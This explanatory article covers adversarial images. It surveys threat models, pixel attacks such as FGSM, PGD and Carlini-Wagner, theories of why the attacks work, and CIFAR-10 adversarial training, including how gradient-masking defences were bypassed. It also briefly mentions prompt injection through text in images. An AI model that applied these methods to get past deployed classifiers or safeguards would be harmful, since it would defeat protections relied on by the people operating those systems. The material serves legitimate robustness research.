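# Imperceptible adversarial images compared with semantic and layered-image attacks

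## What an adversarial image is and how attackers are described

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. It can be a sound recording, an email or a computer program, but much of the research concerns images. The best-known adversarial images look ordinary. An attacker shifts the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for people to notice, and a model that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy. Other attackers make visible changes, such as putting stickers on a road sign, and others build a file that holds two pictures, one that people see and one that the model processes.

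The definition comes from Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopted it in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* because it focuses on the attacker. Under this definition, an image is adversarial if someone made it to cause an error, whatever it looks like. Many papers use the term more narrowly, for a small change to an image that the model had handled correctly. That usage dates from 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the term and showed that such changes could fool neural networks trained to recognise images. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace the general idea to work on spam filters in 2004 and, in an early form, to 1988.

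### From a picture to a label

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels. Each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, which usually range from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (the maximum). Many classifiers, which are models that sort images into categories, take images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The classifier puts these numbers through a long chain of simple arithmetic, using constants called weights that were set during training. It produces one score for each category, often for a thousand categories, and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The category with the highest probability is the label.

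The loss is a number that measures how wrong an answer is. For classifiers it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 means a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.01 a loss of about 4.6. The gradient gives a slope for each adjustable number, which is the rate at which the loss rises or falls as that number increases slightly. In training, developers compute the gradient for the weights and adjust each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient for the pixel values, which gives 150,528 slopes, one for each value the attacker could change to increase the loss.

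In Gilmer and colleagues' formula for the attacker's usual problem, x is the original image, y is its correct label, L is the loss and δ is the change to the image (the perturbation). The attacker looks for the δ that makes L(x + δ, y) as large as possible while keeping the size of δ within a limit ε. Most of the difficulty is in defining the size of δ.

### Measuring a perturbation

If an attacker changes an image of three grey pixels from (100, 150, 200) to (103, 146, 200), the perturbation is (3, −4, 0). Its L-infinity norm is the largest single change, ignoring the sign, which is 4. Its L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, √(3² + (−4)² + 0²) = 5.

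The choice of norm matters because it can reverse which of two changes counts as larger. Raising all three pixels by 4 gives an L-infinity norm of 4 and an L2 norm of about 6.9, while raising a single pixel by 6 gives 6 on both. An L-infinity limit of 4 therefore allows only the first change, and an L2 limit of 6 allows only the second. Researchers often set an L-infinity limit of 8 brightness levels out of 255, which lets the attacker change all 150,528 values by up to 8 each.

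Neither norm measures what people notice. Suppose a dark row with one bright pixel, (0, 255, 0), moves one place to the right and becomes (0, 0, 255). The L-infinity norm of that change is 255, the highest possible, and the L2 norm is about 361. People would hardly notice a one-pixel shift in a full photograph, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that for most images it is a large perturbation by any norm of this type. They also show altered copies of one photograph that look very different from one another, although all are the same L2 distance from the original. What people notice also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to search. "Imperceptible" is therefore a claim about what people notice under stated viewing conditions, and a norm bound is a rough substitute for it.

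### From file to model and from file to screen

Ordinary software converts an image file into the numbers that enter a model. Formats such as JPEG and PNG store images in compressed form, so the software first decodes the file to rebuild the grid of pixels. JPEG discards fine detail to save space, so an attacker who saves a delicate perturbation as a JPEG may lose part of it.

A PNG file can also hold a fourth number for each pixel, in the alpha channel, which records how transparent the pixel is. If a classifier takes only three numbers per pixel, the software must either drop the fourth or use it to blend the image with a background colour. The software then resizes the image. Shrinking a photograph from 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 224 by 224 leaves about one number for every 239 of the original 36 million. Finally, the software rescales the values, for instance to a range from 0 to 1, and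 passes them to the model. Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, need similar preparation, though the image sizes vary.

A person viewing the file sees a picture that has been processed differently from the model's input. A browser or image viewer also decodes the file, but it blends the transparent parts with whatever colour is behind them, perhaps white on a web page and nearly black in a program with a dark theme. It scales the picture to fit the window rather than to 224 by 224 pixels. What the person sees also depends on the display, the light in the room and their eyesight.

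A person and a model can receive different pictures from the same file because of how software handles transparency or resizing. This happens if the browser applies the alpha channel and the model's software drops it. It can also happen if shrinking the image keeps a scattering of pixels that nobody would pick out at full size. In such cases the model may classify its input correctly, and the fault lies in the software that prepares that input. With a small pixel perturbation, the person and the model receive nearly the same picture, and the model misclassifies it. A defender needs to know which of these has happened, since retraining the model can't recover a picture lost in resizing.

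When an image is a photograph of a real object, its route to the model starts at the camera, so an attacker who alters the object must also account for distance, angle and lighting.

### What the attacker wants and knows

Security researchers describe an attacker with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong output, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any label other than "cat". If the model has a thousand categories, 999 labels count as success for an untargeted attack and only one for a targeted attack. The attack success rate, the share of attacked images on which the attacker gets the intended error, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which goal it refers to.

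Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and can compute the gradient exactly. Vassilev and colleagues call this a very strong assumption but defend using it to test against the worst case.

A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the model's answers. If the answers include probabilities, the attacker can estimate the slopes by altering the image slightly and seeing how the probabilities change. If they include only a label, the attacker can trace the boundary where the label changes. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, whereas a method that needed one query for each of the 150,528 values would be impractical.

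A no-box attacker has no access to the target model. The attacker usually computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, which they control and whose internals they know fully, and then tries the image on the target. Researchers say that an adversarial image transfers when it works on a model other than the one used to make it. One explanation is that different models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between categories.

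Gilmer and colleagues stress that it also matters who moves first. If the attacker must choose a method first, the defender can collect the resulting images and train a model to handle them, but once a defender has released a finished model, the attacker can study it and design an attack to get past its defences. Published defences have often failed in the second situation. For instance, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

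### What the attacker may change

Gilmer and colleagues describe the remaining part of the threat model, the attacker's freedom of action, with five constraints. Under the first two, the attacker starts from an image they did not choose, while under the other three they can make the input from scratch.

| Constraint | Who picks the starting image? | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Someone else | People cannot tell the altered image from the original |
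| Content-preserving perturbation | Someone else | The content survives, for example the same person is still clearly recognisable |
| Non-suspicious input | The attacker, if there is one | The input looks to people like a genuine one |
| Content-constrained input | The attacker, if there is one | The input carries a certain kind of content, for example a cat, though any cat will do |
| Unconstrained input | The attacker, if there is one | Nothing |

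It is hard to find an everyday situation in which an attacker's altered image must be indistinguishable from the original. A hypothetical case is a newspaper picture desk that compares every photograph it receives, side by side, with an original in its archive. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers had to meet this constraint and found none. Stealth often helps attackers deny what they did or continue for longer before anyone notices, but they may still succeed with a visible change.

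Their example of a content-preserving perturbation is an illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match. The streamer has to get past an automatic copyright check while keeping the fight watchable. Viewers who have paid nothing will tolerate cropping, a wide border or a recording filmed off a television screen.

In the non-suspicious case, people on a ban list want to get one of their group past face-recognition cameras and into a guarded area. The guards do not know the banned faces and have no original to compare a disguise with. They only check that everyone's face is visible and that nobody behaves oddly, so any disguise works if it passes for a real, mostly uncovered face.

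Email spam is a familiar example of a content-constrained attack. Spammers sometimes put the advertisement in an image, which they create from scratch in whatever form gets through the filter. Unlike the boxing streamer, who has to deliver one particular fight, the spammer can change the message freely as long as it still advertises something.

A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition has no constraints on the input. Nobody is watching, so the thief can hold up a mask, a photograph or a meaningless pattern.

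Which constraint applies to an attacker depends on the setting. Without the guards, the people on the ban list would be as unconstrained as the phone thief. Of the people who look at the image, the boxing audience is on the attacker's side and the guards are on the defender's.

### Visible and harmful are separate questions

The harm an attack does depends on how a system uses the wrong answer, not only on whether people can see the change. An invisible change that makes a phone file a dog photo under "cats" hurts nobody, but a change of the same size to a hospital scan might. Visible attacks have also succeeded outside the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues cite US federal prosecutors' account of a New Jersey man who wore various wigs to get fake driver's licences past a face-recognition service, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. They also describe a study of a commercial detector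 for phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, and the attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing gradients. This is a small sample from one product, but it fits the view that attackers use the easiest method that works.

### Where NIST uses other words

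NIST's taxonomy has its own terms for much of this. Vassilev and colleagues call the use of adversarial examples against a trained model "evasion" and class it as an "integrity violation", an attack that makes a system's output serve the attacker's purpose. They call the ability to alter inputs "testing data control", the ability to send queries "query access", and a surrogate a "substitute" model. They place "gray-box" attackers, who might know a model's design but not its weights, between white-box and black-box ones. Their black-box category includes attackers with no knowledge at all, so it covers much of what other researchers call no-box.

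The taxonomy's glossary defines an adversarial example as a modified sample that causes a deployed model to misclassify or misbehave. A spam image made from scratch is not a modified sample, so it fits Goodfellow's definition better. For models that generate text or pictures, the taxonomy adds "prompt injection", in which untrusted input overrides the application designer's instructions. An example would be a picture containing written commands that a vision-language model follows.

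The latest final edition is from 2025. NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks against agentic systems, which are models that take actions as well as give answers. NIST now writes "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the earlier edition had "AI".

### Three families of attack on images

Pixel attacks add a small perturbation, usually under a norm bound, and aim to meet the first of the five constraints, that people see no difference. Work on these attacks includes the panda that a classifier labels a gibbon, the CIFAR-10 benchmark for defences, small perturbations against commercial vision-language models, and experiments that test whether people really see no difference.

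Semantic attacks change visible properties or content, such as colour, pose, objects or words, without changing what a person would consider the correct answer. Examples include recoloured images, regenerated images, stickers on a stop sign, and an apple with a paper label that reads "iPod". The attacker typically has to preserve the content, and sometimes also has to avoid suspicion.

Layered-image attacks use an image that contains two pictures, one that people see and another that the model processes. Transparent image files and large images that change when they are shrunk both exploit differences between how an image is displayed and how it is prepared for the model. In these attacks, the picture that people see usually has to look innocent. With hidden pictures that people can see but models miss, the attacker instead needs people to make out the concealed content, much as a spammer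 needs people to read an advertisement.

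## A panda classified as a gibbon: how tiny pixel changes fool a classifier

### The first adversarial photographs

By 2013 neural networks had become good at recognising objects in photographs, and researchers assumed that a tiny change to a photograph would not alter a good network's answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested this assumption in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by searching for the smallest perturbation δ that, when added to an image x, would make the network output a label t of their choice. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, they sought to minimise the L2 norm ‖δ‖₂ subject to two conditions: the network had to label x + δ as t, and every value of x + δ had to stay between 0 and 1 so that the result was still a valid image.

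A label switches abruptly from one category to another, so a search has no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore minimised c‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t) instead. The loss L falls smoothly as the network comes closer to labelling the image t, and the constant c sets the weight given to distortion. They ran the search with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, for different values of c and looked for the closest image that the network labelled t. The method cannot guarantee the smallest perturbation, because a neural network's loss has many separate valleys and the search may settle in one that isn't the deepest.

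They tried it on small networks that read handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, on the ImageNet classifier AlexNet, and on QuocNet, a network with about a billion adjustable numbers trained on some 10 million images from YouTube. For every image they tried on every network, they found a misclassified copy that was hard to tell from the original. AlexNet labelled every photograph in a random sample of altered images "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 such examples was 0.0065, or about 1.7 brightness levels out of 255. Random noise did far less damage. A digit network still correctly read about half of a set of digits that noise had made hardly legible to people, but none of the adversarial digits, whose distortion was about one-sixteenth as strong.

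Szegedy and colleagues were more surprised that the same images fooled other networks. To check whether the errors were specific to one training run, they split MNIST's 60,000 training images into two halves. They trained two networks of different sizes on one half, and a third network, the same size as the first, on the other half. Perturbations computed for the first network fooled it every time. They fooled the second network on 26.2% of test images and the third on 5.9%, compared with 2.6% and 2.4% for random noise of similar strength. Scaling the perturbations up to a distortion of 0.1 raised the rates to 98% and 43%, while noise of that strength still caused under 3% errors. The larger perturbations therefore often transferred even between networks that had no training images in common.

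Security researchers had separately developed a similar method. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, presented at a conference in 2013 and posted online in 2017, Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to alter samples so that they evaded a deployed classifier. They treated this as a way for designers to test a system before relying on it, and applied it to neural networks and support vector machines, an older type of classifier. A follow-up, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), found that an attacker who did not know the classifier could train a surrogate on other data and still evade the real one reliably.

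### One step along the gradient

L-BFGS was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here ∇ₓL(x, y) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and "sign" keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. If the slopes for three pixel values are 0.3, −0.002 and 0.08, the attacker raises the first and third values by ε and lowers the second by ε. The size of each slope doesn't matter, because an L-infinity limit lets the attacker change every value by up to ε, and a smaller change would leave part of that allowance unused.

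The best-known example from Goodfellow and colleagues starts with a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They added a perturbation with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two images look the same. The formula only increases the loss for "panda", without targeting another label, yet the network's confidence was much higher for the wrong label than for the right one. An attacker who wants a particular label t can use the targeted form, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives as x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t)), to take a step that lowers the loss for t.

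Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a model much simpler than GoogLeNet. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of 150,528 pixel values by a weight and adding up the results. The weights have an average size of 0.01, and some are positive and some negative. Changing one pixel value by 0.007 shifts the score by only 0.00007. But the attacker can match the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, so that every shift goes the same way:

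150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007 ≈ 10.5

Random noise of the same size picks its signs by coin toss, and most of the shifts cancel. The typical total grows with the square root of the number of values, which is about 388:

388 × 0.01 × 0.007 ≈ 0.03

Classifiers turn scores into probabilities with exponentials, so a shift of 10.5 in the gap between two scores multiplies the odds of one label over the other by about 36,000, while a shift of 0.03 changes them by about 3%. In general, with n inputs and weights of average size m, the aligned perturbation shifts the score by εmn and noise shifts it by roughly εm√n. Both have an L-infinity norm of ε, regardless of the number of pixels.

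The fast gradient sign method gives the worst possible perturbation within the limit for a model this simple. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. At the same setting, a deeper network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. This ε allows each pixel to change by a quarter of the full brightness range, which is easy to see, although people can still read the digits. The results are therefore better evidence of the method's strength than of its invisibility.

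### Many small steps

On large photographs, making a single step larger soon stops helping the attacker. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that the fast gradient sign method produced error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet for every ε from 2 to 32, so allowing pixel changes sixteen times as large made little difference. The method measures the slopes only once, at the original image, and they may have changed by the time the pixels have moved far.

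Alexey Kurakin and colleagues therefore took several shorter steps and measured the slopes again after each one. Aleksander Mądry and colleagues made a version of this, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard test for defences. It runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the limit ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
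4. Bring back any value that is now more than ε from the original or outside the valid brightness range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often 10 to 100 times. Testers may also restart from several random points and keep whichever result works.

In symbols, x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y))), where Π is the projection and k counts the steps. With ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel value that starts at 100 goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108 if its slope stays positive. A fifth step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. If the slope then turns negative because other pixels have changed, the value goes back down to 106, a correction the one-step method can't make. Under an L2 limit, the attacker moves a fixed distance along the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation if it is too long.

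Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared such methods on 1,000 images with an L-infinity limit of 16 out of 255. They computed every perturbation on one network, ResNet-50, then tested the images on seven other ordinary models.

| Method | Success on ResNet-50 | Success on the seven other models |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 49.2% | 11.9% to 54.6% |
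| Iterative, ten steps | 99.6% | 7.5% to 36.5% |
| Iterative with momentum, ten steps | 99.9% | 14.5% to 57.9% |

The ten-step attack almost always fooled the network the attacker could see into, but it transferred worse than the single step. A high success rate against a known model is therefore a poor guide to how an attack will do against an unknown one. The extra steps probably fit the perturbation to details of ResNet-50 that other models don't share. Momentum reduces this problem. The attacker keeps a running total of past gradients and steps in its direction instead of following each new gradient alone, which smooths out sudden turns. GRA, another gradient-based method in the comparison, fooled the same seven models on 46.3% to 84.6% of images.

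### Asking for the smallest change

PGD fixes the size of the perturbation and makes the loss as large as it can. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to the original question of how small a perturbation can be and still produce the chosen label. They minimised

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

and used a different function f to measure how far the attack still was from success. Their preferred choice compares the raw scores that the network computes before it converts them into probabilities. It takes the highest score of any other label and subtracts the score of the target. If "panda" leads with 12 and the target "gibbon" has 7, f is 5. It reaches zero when "gibbon" draws level, and in the basic version it goes no lower, so all further effort goes into shrinking δ. An attacker who wants a more confident error can let f fall to −κ, which pushes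 the target's score ahead of the rest by a margin of κ.

Carlini and Wagner tried seven functions for f. The worst, the ordinary training loss used in earlier attacks, produced perturbations about three times as large as the best. They also found that the slope of the target's probability is tiny near the original image and grows very quickly on the way to an adversarial one, so no single value of c works all the way. Raw scores change much more evenly.

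To keep every pixel value between 0 and 1, Carlini and Wagner wrote each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies in that range, and searched over w. They chose c by binary search, using 20 rounds of up to 10,000 gradient descent steps each. The attack is slower than PGD, though none of their attacks took more than a few minutes per image. Finally, they rounded every pixel to a whole brightness level, which could undo the attack because the perturbations were so small.

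Carlini and Wagner tested attacks on the ImageNet classifier Inception v3, with target labels picked at random. The one-step method succeeded on 2% of images, whatever the size of ε. The iterative method succeeded on 99%, with changes whose L-infinity norm averaged about 2.6 brightness levels. Their own attack succeeded on every image, with an average of about 1.5. In an extreme case, they caused an error by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value, a change of one brightness level.

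The attack also showed that a defence can look strong when it has only been tested against weak attacks. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's probabilities, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded against it on 100% of images. They found that distillation had made the network's scores about a hundred times larger, so its probabilities were almost exactly 0 or 1 and the computer rounded their slopes to zero. Earlier attacks relied on those slopes to find adversarial images, so they failed even though such images still existed.

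### One perturbation for many images

All of these methods compute a new perturbation for each image. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed in 2017 that a single "universal" perturbation can make a network misclassify many images. They built one by going through a collection of photographs and, whenever the current perturbation failed to fool the network, adding the smallest extra change that did. They kept the combined perturbation within a norm limit. An attacker can prepare such a perturbation in advance and add it to pictures they have never seen.

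Goodfellow and colleagues had already given a reason to expect universal perturbations. In their linear model, the best perturbation depends on the weights and not on the image, so the same pattern shifts every image's score by the same amount. Real networks are not fully linear, and a universal perturbation doesn't work on every image, but its existence shows that many images share a direction in which the network is easy to fool.

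### Are networks too linear?

Researchers still disagree about why these attacks work. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial images lie in "pockets" that are so rare that ordinary testing never finds them, yet are close to nearly every image, as the rational numbers are close to every real number. They also calculated an upper limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight main layers could magnify a change. These limits range from 2.75 to 11 times and multiply to nearly 800,000. They pointed out that a high limit permits instability but doesn't prove that it occurs. It also doesn't explain transfer.

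Goodfellow and colleagues thought adversarial images arise because networks behave too much like the simple linear model above. Designers choose components that respond almost linearly because they make networks easier to train, but they also make networks easier to fool with small changes. Goodfellow and colleagues doubted the pockets explanation because, if adversarial images came from irregularities in a very complicated function, different networks should have different adversarial images. Instead, networks often fail on the same image and even agree on the wrong label.

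"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports that moving an image steadily in the adversarial direction produces long unbroken stretches of wrong answers instead of isolated pockets. The paper also tested images that had fooled a deep network on a plain linear classifier. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near patterns it has stored, the figure was 54.3%. Carlini and Wagner later found that the score for the attacker's chosen label rises almost in a straight line between an original image and its adversarial copy, with a correlation above 0.9.

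The PGD results limit how far the linear account applies. If a network were linear across the attacker's whole range, one step would work as well as ten, but on ResNet-50 it worked half as well. When Carlini and Wagner let ε vary and accepted any wrong label, the one-step method succeeded on every Inception v3 image with a change of about one brightness level. Although the two tests used different networks, together they suggest that a network is nearly linear close to an image and less so further away. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, add that researchers have found adversarial images that don't fit the local linear pattern, and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust.

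The claim that the number of pixels matters has held up better. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested the same kinds of image at several resolutions. On one dataset, the average squared change needed for an untargeted attack fell about fifteenfold as the resolution rose from 64 to 400. The experiments did not show whether the cause was the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the structure of real images or something about neural networks. The linear argument is similarly incomplete, because it explains how many tiny changes add up but not why a trained network would give weight to patterns that people cannot see.

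### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that small perturbations can fool a classifier because of what it learns in training. Training rewards a classifier for correct labels, whatever it uses to find them, and images may contain faint patterns that do correlate with the labels. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, which means that it tends to point to the right label. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation for each image. A useful but non-robust feature helps classify ordinary images, but a small perturbation can make it point to the wrong label.

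To test whether such features exist, they built a training set that looks mislabelled. For each image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, they picked a target category and used PGD to add a perturbation that made an ordinary classifier choose it. They then labelled the image with that category, so a picture that any person would still recognise as a dog could be labelled "cat". They limited the perturbation's L2 norm to 0.5, which is about 2.3 brightness levels per pixel value if spread evenly. They then trained a new classifier in the ordinary way on these pictures alone, and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

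| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Accuracy on nine ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, target picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target always the next category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the stronger evidence because every dog in that set carries the same wrong label. A classifier that learned from what people see would have learned the wrong name for each category and scored close to zero on the test. The classifier got 43.7% right, so it must have learned useful information about the categories from perturbations that look like noise. With random targets, the perturbation may also slightly strengthen visible features of the target. Gabriel Goh measured this effect and found that it could account for only a small amount of accuracy.

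In the reverse experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep only what an adversarially trained network (one trained on attacks against itself) responded to. Ordinary training on the rebuilt set gave a classifier with 85.4% accuracy on normal images and 48.2% under a PGD attack with an L2 limit of 0.25, compared with 95.3% and 4.5% for ordinary training on the original set. Part of the weakness therefore comes from the data, because changing only the images made the classifier much harder to fool.

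This account also offers an explanation for transfer. Networks trained on similar data learn similar faint patterns, so a perturbation that reverses a pattern for one network reverses it for others. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the last of the mislabelled sets, adversarial images from the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from that set.

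Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that this explanation does not cover every case. Preetum Nakkiran had constructed adversarial images that did not transfer and taught a new classifier nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and distinguishes them from images that change a real feature of the data. *Natural Jammers* (2026) describes two further objections. Work from 2021 found that only some non-robust features drive the wrong predictions, and work from 2023 argued that non-robust features are useful only when a network learns from labelled examples. That would make them shortcuts for one task instead of general facts about images. They still seem common within labelled tasks, and *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports them in medical images too.

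### Features that share neurons

Neither account predicts which perturbation will fool a given network. Researchers have recently looked for an answer in how networks store information. Researchers who study networks' internals often treat each feature a network can detect, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in the space of its neurons' activity. A layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 perpendicular directions. If it stores more features than that, some directions must overlap, and switching on one feature partly switches on others. Researchers call this arrangement superposition and the unwanted overlap interference.

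Interference does little harm on ordinary images because few features are active at once. Suppose the direction for "gibbon" overlaps by 0.05 with each of 200 unrelated features. A normal photograph might activate four of them at full strength, which adds 0.2 to the "gibbon" reading. An attacker who raises all 200 by 0.1 adds 1.0. The perturbation would look like noise because it consists of faint traces of 200 features unrelated to gibbons.

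Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small artificial networks where they could calculate the best attack from the overlaps. They gave each network evidence for several categories and passed it through a layer with fewer dimensions than categories. PGD's perturbations closely matched the calculated ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). When the layer had one dimension per category, the overlaps disappeared and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Successful attacks transferred 98% of the time between networks whose training data pushed them into nearly identical feature arrangements, compared with only 5% between networks with different arrangements.

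The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common modern design, with a narrow layer before the output. They then tested whether the overlaps between categories predicted which other labels' scores an attack would raise or lower. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. But the two-dimensional network classified only 58.7% of normal images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one, so the prediction worked best in a network too inaccurate for practical use. They also found correlations of up to 0.79 without a narrow layer, when strong weight decay, a common training setting that keeps weights small, confined the network's activity to a few dimensions. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but may not be necessary.

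Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the larger claim that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 neurons, more superposition made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They could measure superposition only indirectly in ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier, by training a second network to break its activity down into separate features. The second network did this more accurately for versions of ResNet18 that were harder to fool, which they took as a sign of less superposition. PGD images also activated 2.8 times as many features as normal images in ResNet18's last stage. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, objects that other differences between the versions could explain the more accurate breakdown,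 and that nobody has ruled them out.

The storage account and the account based on faint patterns may be compatible. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on how its direction overlaps with those that decide the label. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes a link in the other direction, in which adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, leaving fewer features to store and so less overlap. The dropped features did have more interference, on average, than those the networks kept. No experiment has yet changed the amount of superposition directly in a full-sized classifier and then measured how easy the classifier is to fool. Gorton and Lewis could not do this because they had no way to control superposition in a real network.

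## The CIFAR-10 robustness benchmark: what defences against small perturbations have achieved

CIFAR-10 is an easy test for a modern classifier. Its pictures measure only 32 by 32 pixels and fall into ten categories, such as horse, ship and truck. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) puts the best accuracy on record at 99.5%. The test becomes much harder when an attacker may change each of an image's 3,072 pixel values by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences, lists an ordinary network that correctly labels 94.78% of unaltered test images and none of the attacked ones. Researchers call the first figure clean accuracy and the second robust accuracy. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model labels it correctly both unaltered and under every attack in the test.

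### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, developers attack a model while it learns and train it on the attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

min_θ 𝔼₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights and 𝔼 for the average over images x and labels y. The inner part is the attacker's usual problem of raising the loss as far as the limit ε allows. The outer part is the developer's problem of choosing the weights that minimise the average worst-case loss. If the worst-case loss for an image is close to zero, no allowed perturbation can fool the model on that image.

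Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For CIFAR-10 their training loop ran as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Move each image to a random point within 8 brightness levels of the original.
3. Hold the weights fixed and take seven PGD steps of 2 levels each to raise the loss.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked images and adjust the weights slightly to lower it.
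5. Go on to the next batch, and compute new perturbations each time, because the weights have changed.

Training against PGD only works if PGD finds perturbations close to the worst case. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their losses were very similar. The researchers concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients would probably not find perturbations with much higher loss, although they could not rule out rare exceptions. Networks trained against the weaker one-step attack with a large ε learned to resist only its few typical perturbations and stayed vulnerable to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes put every image in the same category.

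Mądry and colleagues' large network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. They called this "still far from satisfactory", but it was a large improvement over having no defence. Adversarial training also takes much more computation, because every PGD step requires another pass through the network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that the usual ten-step attack multiplies the computation for each round of training by nine.

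### Defences that hid their gradients

Researchers proposed other defences that were meant to work well without this extra computation, but most of them soon failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference, all presented as robust against white-box attackers. Seven relied mainly on making the gradient useless to an attacker. The paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

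This effect is called gradient masking. If a defence makes the gradients zero, random or wrong, PGD fails, but the model is no harder to fool. Defensive distillation was an earlier example.

Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the encoding's slope is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to get the model's answer but computed the slopes as if each jump were a smooth ramp. These slopes were slightly wrong but good enough to guide an attack over many steps.

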